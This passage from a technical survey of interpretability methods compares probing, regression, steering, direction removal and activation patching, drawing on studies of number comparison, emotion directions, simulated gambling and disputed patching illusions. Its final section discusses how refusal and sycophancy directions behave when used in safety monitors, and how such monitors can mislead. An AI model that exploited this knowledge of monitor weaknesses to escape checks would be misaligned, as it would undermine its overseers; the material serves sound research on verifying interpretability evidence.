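This quantity is zero when the model stores the inputs separately, whatever form they take, as in the log map. If the readings follow expected value itself, in units of $10, the quantity is 16 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 9, so some part of the activation must depend on the combination of probability and prize. The test requires the raw projection because dividing by the activation's length, as cosine similarity does, or applying σ can create an interaction between inputs that the model stored separately.

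An effect that changes sign between wins and losses is stronger evidence, because rescaling can't produce it from separate inputs. But it doesn't establish that the model has a variable for the gamble's value. Each layer applies nonlinear functions to mixtures of its inputs, so a linear probe can recover many combinations that serve no particular purpose in the network. One example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, so each input's effect reverses when the other changes. *Compressed Computation* (2025) recounts an observation that XOR directions are common in models, and finds one in a toy network for a problem about the AND function. The weights needed to read XOR were about 2.4 times as long as those needed to read a single input, which suggests that the XOR signal was much weaker.

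Readable combinations are also common in language models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) searched three models for arithmetic quantities and decoded 89% of 1,620 candidates. Most pairs of quantities occupied more similar parts of the activation space than expected by chance, partly because the quantities are functions of the same digits.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how far such evidence can mislead. They trained small transformers to convert a number N to base B and report the digit at position D. The formula is

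⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. The models answered 99.83% of new problems correctly. At the token for D, linear probes recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and N / Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96, where R² is the share of variance that a prediction explains. This looks like a model working through the formula. A linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 for the power and 0.50 for the quotient, so the inputs alone didn't seem to explain the result.

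That baseline was too weak, because the same probes also did well on untrained copies of the networks, in some cases nearly as well as on the trained ones. Random nonlinear layers were enough to make the quotient readable, even though no sum of separate functions of the three inputs could reproduce it. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from the D token with the values from another problem. The answer never changed when the two problems differed only in N or only in B, but when they differed only in D, 99.84% of answers switched to the other problem's. Since the quotient depends on all three inputs, the model wasn't passing it along this route. A wider search found mostly separate routes for N, B and D.

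### Changing the operation

A stricter test keeps the numbers the same and changes the required calculation. Merin compared word problems that require a + b − c with otherwise identical ones that require a − b − c. A general mixture of a and b would make a + b and a − b about equally prominent in both versions. If the model computes the intermediate value each problem requires, a + b should be more prominent in the first version and a − b in the second.

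Comparing probe accuracies didn't work for this. In a test where the model was about to write the intermediate value, even random functions of the two numbers were readable with an accuracy of at least 0.99, which left no room for the right function to stand out. Merin therefore compared how much of the activations' variance each function explained, after removing what separate copies of the inputs and the answer could explain. These are the results for Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times:

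| Problem | Explained by a + b | Explained by a − b |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| a − b − c | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The needed value explains more in both rows. Its average advantage is about 0.63 times the average share it explains. This ratio was at most 0.19 in all 420 simulated mixtures without a computed value. The effect is real but small. Since a + b equals the answer plus c, the same pattern would also appear if the model reached the answer some other way and then combined it with c.

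For gambles, the team could compare "You win $X with probability P" with "You win $X unless an event with probability P happens". The value is P · X in the first and (1 − P) · X in the second, so the readings should rise with P in the first and fall in the second. But a model that separately stores the chance of winning and the prize would pass this test too, so the swap can supplement a check for an interaction but can't replace it.

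### Predicting activations from properties

A map shows how one reading depends on the chosen properties, but not how much of the activation those properties account for. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) measures this by reversing the prediction, fitting a regression that predicts the activation from all the listed properties together. It then refits the regression with one group of properties left out at a time. The increase in unexplained variance is what that group contributes beyond the others.

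A regression's results can differ greatly from a probe's. In wav2vec2, a speech model, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But leaving the speech-sound or acoustic features out of the regression increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did. After the model was fine-tuned to recognize speakers, a probe could still identify speech sounds from its top layers, but leaving out the speech-sound features barely increased the unexplained variance.

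*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* uses a similar test in a simulation with two hidden variables. A linear probe could recover both variables almost perfectly from a random, untrained network once the network was about 100 units wide. But the variables explained only about 20% of the variance in the features of wide untrained networks, compared with 99% in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights to output the variables. A low share shows that the variables don't dominate the activation, but a small signal could still affect what the model does.

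For the gambles, the regression can't give log expected value a contribution of its own, because log P and log X already add up to it. But it does estimate the vectors a and b, and their contributions can be rearranged:

a log P + b log X = ½(a + b)(log P + log X) + ½(a − b)(log P − log X)

The first term follows log expected value. The second distinguishes gambles that have the same expected value. If the vectors for the stored quantities are perpendicular and equally long, the shares of the variance from these two terms are as follows:

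| What the activation stores | Follows log expected value | Separates equal-valued gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability and log prize | 50% | 50% |
| Both of these and log expected value | 75% | 25% |
| Log expected value only | 100% | 0% |

So a share well above 50% would be some evidence for a combined quantity, even when the map has no interaction. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a vector that responds to the size of any number would also raise the share. Running the same regression on the grid of canceled gambles would test whether the vector does this.

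Shen and colleagues warn that, in this method, a group's contribution depends on how richly the researcher describes that group, and that properties missing from the list can still matter. The method is also purely observational, so it can't show that the model uses any of the properties.

### Order, intervals and comparisons between models

What a team can conclude from the size of a reading depends on its scale:

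| Claim | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Gamble A reads as better than gamble B | Readings that rise with the property across the inputs compared |
| Equal intervals | A exceeds B by as much as B exceeds C | An independent standard for equal differences |
| Comparison between models | One model values A more than another does | A unit that both models share |

A monotonic curve, one that only rises or only falls, supports only the first claim. Readings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at four increasing doses and readings of 1, 5, 6 and 7 both show that the reading rises with the dose. In the second case, the projection moved four times as far on the first increase in dose as on the next. This doesn't show that the model's worry rose four times as much, because later layers might barely respond to that part of the range.

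With a crossed grid, we can also check whether doubling the prize adds the same amount at every probability. But passing this check doesn't single out one scale, because effects that add in log expected value multiply in expected value, and both scales give the same order.

To compare models, a team can convert readings into dollars by finding, for each gamble, the guaranteed payment that has the same reading in the same model. If a 10% chance of $400 matches a guaranteed $40 in one model and $25 in another, the team can compare those dollar amounts, although the raw readings share no unit. This method uses only the order and equality of readings within each model. It still assumes that both directions measure value and that their readings mean the same thing for guaranteed payments as for gambles.

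### Logarithmic distances between numbers

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that even a very regular map can leave much unknown. Under Weber's law, people notice a difference between two amounts when the ratio between them is large enough. A logarithmic internal scale would explain this because it places 10 and 20 as far apart as 100 and 200. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, averaged each number's activations over the sentences, and measured the distance between every pair of numbers at each layer.

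In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences in log magnitude explained 83% to 88% of the variance in distance, while plain differences explained 14% to 32%. The logarithm fitted better at all 16 of the later layers in both Llama and Mistral, for durations and spatial distances as well as numbers. The number of digits also grows with magnitude and could have produced a similar pattern, but it accounted for only 8% to 15% of the variance, compared with 55% to 63% for log magnitude. These results rule out equal spacing, but they don't show that the models encode a logarithm specifically, because, as Cacioli acknowledges, other smooth curves that compress large numbers would give similar rank correlations.

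Cacioli also trained a probe to predict log magnitude. The probe was bound to fit perfectly at every layer because it had only 26 numbers to fit in 4,096 dimensions, so the fit couldn't help choose a layer. As a separate check, Cacioli required the main axis of variation among the 26 averages to correlate with log magnitude at more than 0.80.

The geometry didn't predict how accurately the models compared quantities. When asked to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama was right 78.5% of the time and Mistral 74.8%. On durations and spatial distances, both were at chance, with 47% to 50% correct, although the geometry there was also logarithmic. Cacioli concludes that geometry doesn't guarantee competence. But the prompts mixed units, and the activations for equal amounts in different units were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. The models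 may have failed to convert units rather than to compare magnitudes. Cacioli's plan called for a rerun with a single unit in this case, but it didn't take place. The differences between activations for equal amounts also weaken the map itself, because a representation of duration should place "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" together.

Cacioli added the probe's direction to the activations while the models compared numbers. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern was still modest, this changed the probability of the answer by 0.028 on average, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. In Mistral, the ratios were 2.9 at an early layer and 2.3 at the layer with the strongest pattern. A change at a late layer has fewer layers left in which to affect the answer, and later layers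 might use magnitude in a form that this direction doesn't capture. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the late geometry is useless, but it is a reason not to assume that the model does its comparing at the layer with the tidiest map.

### Criteria for calling something a representation

The philosophy paper *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for a pattern of activations to count as a representation of a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. For Harding, a successful probe establishes only the first criterion. Establishing the second requires an intervention that removes the information, leaves the activations otherwise unchanged, and makes the system perform worse.

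Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for beliefs, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, overlap with these. Their accuracy criterion corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and their use criterion is close to his. They add coherence and uniformity because many other properties coincide with truth on any dataset with settled answers. In their earlier work, adding negated sentences lowered the accuracy of one set of truth probes from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone isn't enough, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true". A direction whose sign flips from one subject to another counts against uniformity, because Herrmann and Levinstein treat the flipped version as a different decoding rule.

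A map can address some of these criteria:

| Criterion | What a map can contribute |
|---|---|
| Information or accuracy | Direct evidence over the tested range |
| Coherence | A test, if the grid includes equivalent descriptions such as "win with probability 0.4" and "fail to win with probability 0.6" |
| Uniformity | Evidence for the subjects covered, if the direction and its sign stay fixed |
| Use | None |
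| Misrepresentation | Cases where the reading is wrong, but not whether the error affects the model |

Not everyone accepts the last criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for beliefs, because anything that represents truth could assign a sentence the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain a system's failures. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a network that compares the expressions on two faces as one step in a larger task. When the part of the network responsible for that step classifies two different expressions as the same, that misrepresentation helps explain why the final answer is wrong.

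A team can find similar cases among the gambles by collecting the choices in which the model picks the worse option. If the worse option usually has the higher reading, the reading predicts the model's mistakes as well as its successes. A direction that only reflected the true expected value could not predict the mistakes. The wording of a prompt might still shift both the reading and the choice without one causing the other, so the team would have to change the quantity inside the model and see whether the choice changes accordingly.

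## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the quantity

To test whether a model uses a quantity, a team changes the reading inside the model, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. For example, if a model uses its reading of a gamble's value, raising that reading should make it accept gambles it would otherwise turn down.

### Three ways to change a reading

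Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1, so that the reading is r = h · v. Researchers mainly use three interventions:

- **Steering** adds a chosen amount α of the direction: h′ = h + αv
- **Removal** subtracts everything the activation has along the direction: h′ = h − rv
- **Patching** gives the activation the reading r* that another input produces: h′ = h + (r* − r)v

The model then continues its computation from h′. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8). The activation h = (5, 0) has a reading of 3, and another input's activation, (5, 5), has a reading of 7.

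| Intervention | New activation | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with α = 10 | (11, 8) | 13 |
| Removal | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
| Patching from (5, 5) | (7.4, 3.2) | 7 |

Patching, steering and removal all move the activation along the same line and differ only in how far. Patching sets the reading to one that the model produces on a real input, while steering and removal can move it far outside the normal range. If readings normally lie between 48 and 52, for example, removal sets them to 0, which amounts to very strong steering. Replacing each reading with the average avoids this, because it erases the differences between inputs while keeping the readings in their normal range.

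| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering changes the output as predicted | Later layers can respond to this direction | Whether they respond to it at ordinary readings |
| After removal, the output no longer follows the quantity | The model relies on something along this direction | Whether that something is the intended quantity |
| Patching makes the output match the other input's | An ordinary difference in readings is enough to change the output | Whether the change takes the model's usual route |

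### Controls

Steering far enough in any direction will change a model's output, so a team should repeat the steering with random vectors of the same length. Directions built from shuffled labels are a stricter control. Removal needs a different control because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions holds on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Subtracting a random vector as long as the removed part is a fairer comparison.

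The team should also measure outputs that steering should not change. If steering makes a model accept bad gambles, it may only have made the model say "yes" more often or damaged its arithmetic. Rewording the question so that "no" means accepting the gamble would reveal the first problem, and asking the model to do arithmetic with the same numbers would reveal the second.

Steering at several strengths in both directions shows whether the effect grows steadily with strength and reverses with the sign. The test should also cover the conditions in which the team will take readings, since Lampinen and colleagues found that the effect of steering could reverse after a conversation.

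The grid of inputs used for the map allows the most demanding test because the team can use it to predict the size of the effect. In the map of gambles, the reading rises by 1 whenever the expected value doubles. Steering by +1 should therefore make the model treat a gamble with an expected value of $40 like one with an expected value of $80. The team can check this by finding the guaranteed payment at which the model stops preferring the gamble. Steering should double that payment in every cell. If it doubles only where the prize is large, the direction probably doesn't act on expected value. Steering should not have this effect on the grid of canceled gambles.

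### How a model compares two numbers

In one recent study, the geometry of a model's activations fits the mechanism the model uses. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes "The maximum of y₁ and y₂ is" when y₁ and y₂ are two-digit numbers. The model gets every such pair right. To study the geometry, they recorded activations for 2,000 prompts, made from 1,000 pairs in both orders.

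The activations for different numbers lie along a curve, but the model seems to need only straight directions for this task. In layer 14, an attention head copies the first number to the second number's token, where it adds the number along a direction v₁. The second number is already there along another direction, v₂. The relevant part of the activation is then

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are functions of the two numbers. The directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08, and they span a plane in which a straight line separates the pairs with a larger first number from the rest. A linear probe can therefore find out which number is larger before the model has compared them. The model has only stored the two numbers, and the probe does the subtraction.

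Next, some neurons in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of numbers, and others compare the two numbers within such ranges. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results into an answer for the whole range and write it along a single direction.

To test this account, Hindupur and colleagues patched between prompts that differ in one number. For example, they ran the model on (12, 61), where the correct answer is 61, and patched in readings from (99, 61). A successful patch makes the model answer "12", because it changes which position the model treats as holding the larger number, and the model then copies the number in that position. Counting only "12" as a success rules out patches that merely insert the other prompt's answer, "99". They fitted directions on 128 examples and tested them on 400 others. In an earlier attempt, a direction fitted on 16 examples succeeded on all 16 but on only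 69% of new cases.

These are the success rates at the second number's token, judged by the first digit of the answer:

| What they patched | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| v₂ | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂ | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole layer-14 activation | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Answer direction in layer 15 | 100.0% | 65.5% |

Patching each number's direction works only when that number differs, and patching the plane works nearly as well as patching the whole activation, which has 3,584 dimensions. Patching the plane also has fewer side effects. When the second number differed, patching the whole activation usually produced the right first digit but gave the right number in only 11.5% of cases, compared with 94.0% for the plane. In one case, patching the whole activation gave 30 instead of 33 because it brought in the last digit of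 70.

They then set the two coordinates in the plane directly. For each of nine numbers (15, 25 and so on up to 95), they computed the model's average coordinate for numbers within 2 of it. They inserted every combination of nine values for the first number and nine for the second into 64 prompts, and recorded how often the model chose the first number. This 9 × 9 sweep reverses the grid map, since the researchers choose the internal values and observe the answers. The lines of equal probability ran roughly parallel to the line where the two numbers are equal, as expected if the model compares the two coordinates. Because every coordinate was an average from real prompts, the result doesn't depend on extreme values.

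Hindupur and colleagues also identified 12 neurons, six in each of the two layers, that appear to do the comparison. Patching the plane worked much less well when they held these neurons at their old values. This is evidence about how the model gets from the stored numbers to the answer, which a map can't provide. In Cacioli's study of Weber's law, by contrast, steering in Llama worked best at a layer well before the one with the tidiest map.

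The study covers one model and one operation. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, because the model may have other ways to reach that answer. With three numbers, patching changed the answer too rarely to be informative, so they measured how much it shifted the model's preference between answers.

### Emotion directions and preferences

If the model uses a quantity, intervening on directions whose readings predict its choices well should also change those choices strongly. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with their emotion directions for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose one activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system used in chess, so an activity's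 score rose as the model chose it more often.

For each emotion, they correlated the readings on the activities' tokens with the activities' Elo scores. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". They then steered on the tokens of half the activities, left the other half unsteered as a control, and repeated all the comparisons. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then have a 77% chance of winning after "blissful" steering and a 15% chance after "hostile" steering.

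The steering experiment used 35 emotion directions, chosen to include both positive and negative correlations with preference. The correlation between the reading-based result and the steering effect was 0.85. General damage to the model can't easily explain this, because at the same steering strength some directions raised preference and others lowered it.

But the 35 directions aren't 35 independent tests, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion directions differ largely in how pleasant the emotion is. If only pleasantness affected the model's choices, a direction with a large pleasantness component would still predict preferences well and change them strongly, while the other differences between "blissful" and "proud" might have no effect at all. The correlation of 0.85 is good evidence that the model uses something like pleasantness, but not that it uses each emotion separately.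 Removing pleasantness from every direction and repeating the experiment would distinguish between these two claims.

The experiment used a single strength, half the average length of an activation, which is a large push. It also didn't test removing the directions, so it doesn't show how much the model's ordinary preferences depend on them.

### Directions that predict bets and directions that change them

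A direction whose readings predict behavior may fail to change it. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had models play a slot machine that loses 10% of each bet on average. In Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, they compared three directions that might relate to the share of its balance the model bets:

- The readout direction comes from a regression that predicts the bet share from 200 features of the activation, identified by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. It explained 17% of the variance in new games for Gemma and 11% for LLaMA.
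- The behavior-built direction is a difference of means between rounds with unusually large bets and rounds with unusually small ones, given the balance and the round.
- The balance direction tracks how much money is left and how many rounds have passed.

They added each direction to six consecutive layers at strengths from −3 to +3, where one unit is 3% of a typical activation's length. They tested every strength on the same 200 game situations. In a separate test, they removed each direction. The table compares the effect of adding each direction with the effect of adding random directions of the same length, measured in standard deviations of the random directions' effects. The LLaMA figure covers only the highest strength.

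| Model | Direction | Effect of adding | Change in bet share after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Behavior-built | 4.42 | −0.037 |
| Gemma | Readout | 0.76 | −0.003 |
| Gemma | Balance | 0.65 | +0.046 |
| LLaMA | Behavior-built | 3.97 | −0.052 |
| LLaMA | Readout | Within the random range | −0.019 |
| LLaMA | Balance | Within the random range | −0.006 |

Only the behavior-built direction passed both tests. Removing it lowered Gemma's average bet share from 0.066 to 0.028 and LLaMA's from 0.211 to 0.159. Removing the readout direction produced no statistically significant changes. Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction used to read out risk differs from the one that determines the bet.

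A result in their appendix suggests that the failure comes from the sparse features rather than from any general separation between reading a quantity and using it. When they fitted the same readout target on the raw activations instead of the sparse features, the resulting direction did change the bets, from a share of 0.034 at strength −2 to 0.206 at +3. They ran no random directions for this comparison, but the rise is nearly as steep as for the behavior-built direction on Gemma.

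They also tried adding the readout direction only at layer 22, where they had fitted it, and the bets didn't change. This is weak evidence about the direction, because replacing Gemma's whole activation at that layer also had little effect. A prompt asking the model to set its own goal had raised the bet share from 0.051 to 0.216, but patching the layer-22 activations from that prompt into the ordinary one gave a share of only 0.068 to 0.081. A team should try a whole-activation patch like this before interpreting a direction's failure to change behavior.

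The removal results also have a weakness, because setting the reading to zero may have shifted the average reading downward, which would lower bets in the same way as negative steering. In Gemma, removing half of the component reduced the bet share to 0.026, slightly more than full removal did, which supports this concern. In LLaMA, half removal had half the effect of full removal. Replacing the reading with its average would show whether bets stop following the quantity or only become smaller.

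### Why steering can succeed and removal can fail

Suppose the model stores a quantity x along a direction g of length 1 and uses it, but the team's direction v has a cosine of c with g. Steering by α then adds αc to the quantity. The activation xg has a reading of cx along v, so removing v leaves

x − c · cx = (1 − c²)x

along g. A poor direction can therefore steer well if the team pushes hard enough, even though removing it barely affects the quantity:

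| Cosine between v and g | Added by steering with α = 10 | Left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 51% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 10% |

Steering can also succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Later weights may be sensitive to a direction along which ordinary activations hardly vary. Pushing the activation along that direction will change the output, even though the model doesn't use it to distinguish between ordinary inputs.

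Removing a direction can leave the answer unchanged even when the model uses that direction. In the number task, the first number is present at its own token and, after the attention head copies it, at the second number's token. If later layers can use either copy, removing only one may not change the answer. The team can check for remaining copies by fitting a new probe on the activations after removal. If the new probe still recovers the quantity, the unchanged answer doesn't show that the model doesn't use it. Removing the direction at every token and several layers makes a surviving copy less likely, but it also increases the risk of general damage to the model.

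### The dispute over misleading patches

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can mislead, even though it seems safer than steering because it uses readings from real inputs. The paper's simplest example is a network with three hidden units that turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so only h₃ carries x to the output.

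Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from input 5 into input 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, even though v leaves out h₃, the only unit that normally carries the number to the output. The two inputs differ along v only because of h₁, which is disconnected from the output. The patch changes the output through h₂, which is dormant, meaning that it affects the output only when moved from its usual value.

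Makelov and colleagues propose a test for whether a patch relies on a disconnected part of the direction. The test splits the direction into a disconnected part, which later weights map to zero, and a part that affects their output, then patches with the second part alone. If most of the effect disappears, the original patch relied on the disconnected part.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this test also rejects the good direction, (0, 0, 1). The component of that direction along the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this component changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

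That figure depends on the vector's length, which is less than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, restores the full effect and gives an output of 5. But the misleading direction then passes too, because its connected part points the same way. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the good one does. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable in this network, although the good direction fails it only without rescaling.

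The test is more informative in a real model, where later weights read many dimensions. Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should answer "Mary", and it does so partly by tracking which name came first. The researchers trained one direction to carry this information in the residual stream after layer 8, and another inside that layer's MLP, a block of neurons that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed and how often it changed the answer.

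| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction has an effect that the whole MLP activation lacks, and it loses most of that effect without its disconnected part. The residual-stream direction has neither problem.

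Wu and colleagues regard a change in 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, so they see no illusion to explain. They also object to measuring how much of the preference is removed, because a model that lowers its probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 has lost about half its preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, and that three with this much effect would together change the answer. The example also differs from the experiment, in which GPT-2 started out favoring the right name by about 33 to 1. Losing 46.7% of that preference on the log scale would leave odds of about 6 to 1, so the patch had a real effect even if it rarely changed the answer.

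Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that made a larger GPT-2 model change a fact, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it may work only for that pair. Its success is therefore weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

The remaining disagreement is about how to interpret the MLP result. Wu and colleagues consider it a discovery about the network's geometry. On this view, the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel, and the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This is good evidence that a successful patch doesn't require anything the MLP has learned.

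The practical advice is less controversial. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream and tracing which components write and read the direction. Wu and colleagues insist on testing with new examples. A difference of means also has an advantage over a direction trained to change the output. It has almost no component along a dormant direction, because the class averages barely differ there. In the three-unit network, the difference of means points along (1, 0, 1), and patching from input 5 into input 1 gives (5, 0, 5), the activation the network produces for 5.

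This caution applies to one result in the number-comparison study. At the first number's own token in layer 13, patching a trained direction succeeded in 94.0% of cases, while patching the whole activation succeeded in 7.2%. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that training a direction can find shortcuts, but they have other evidence for their account. The direction for the second number is the main axis of variation in the activations, found without training on the model's answers, and patching the plane worked about as well as patching the whole activation.

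### A proposal to require removal

A 2026 forum proposal would require a removal test before anyone relies on a direction in a safety monitor, on the grounds that good detection and successful steering don't show that the model uses the direction. The evidence comes from refusal and sycophancy directions in several model families, fitted both as differences of means and by logistic regression.

All the directions could reportedly steer the models, but removing them gave mixed results. In a Gemma-2 model, removing the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the logistic regression direction lowered it. For sycophancy in a Llama-3 model, removing the difference-of-means direction reduced the behavior, while removing the logistic regression direction had no effect. The proposed explanation for the Gemma result is that the difference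 of means mostly captured some other difference between the classes, such as formality or length. When that direction was refitted without the largest axis of variation within the classes, removing it lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

The proposal uses the cosine between the original and refitted directions to decide which one to remove, with a threshold of 0.80. In 17 of the 22 cases, at least one direction passed, and the rule chose a passing direction in all 17. But the threshold came from the same 22 cases, which cover only two behaviors, so this result doesn't show that the rule will work elsewhere.

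The proposal also treats a removal that doesn't change the model's behavior as evidence that the model wasn't using the direction, though it acknowledges that other components might restore the lost signal. A team that gets this result should check for another copy of the signal in the model before rejecting the direction. A monitor that only has to detect refusals can still use the direction even if removing it doesn't change the model's behavior.
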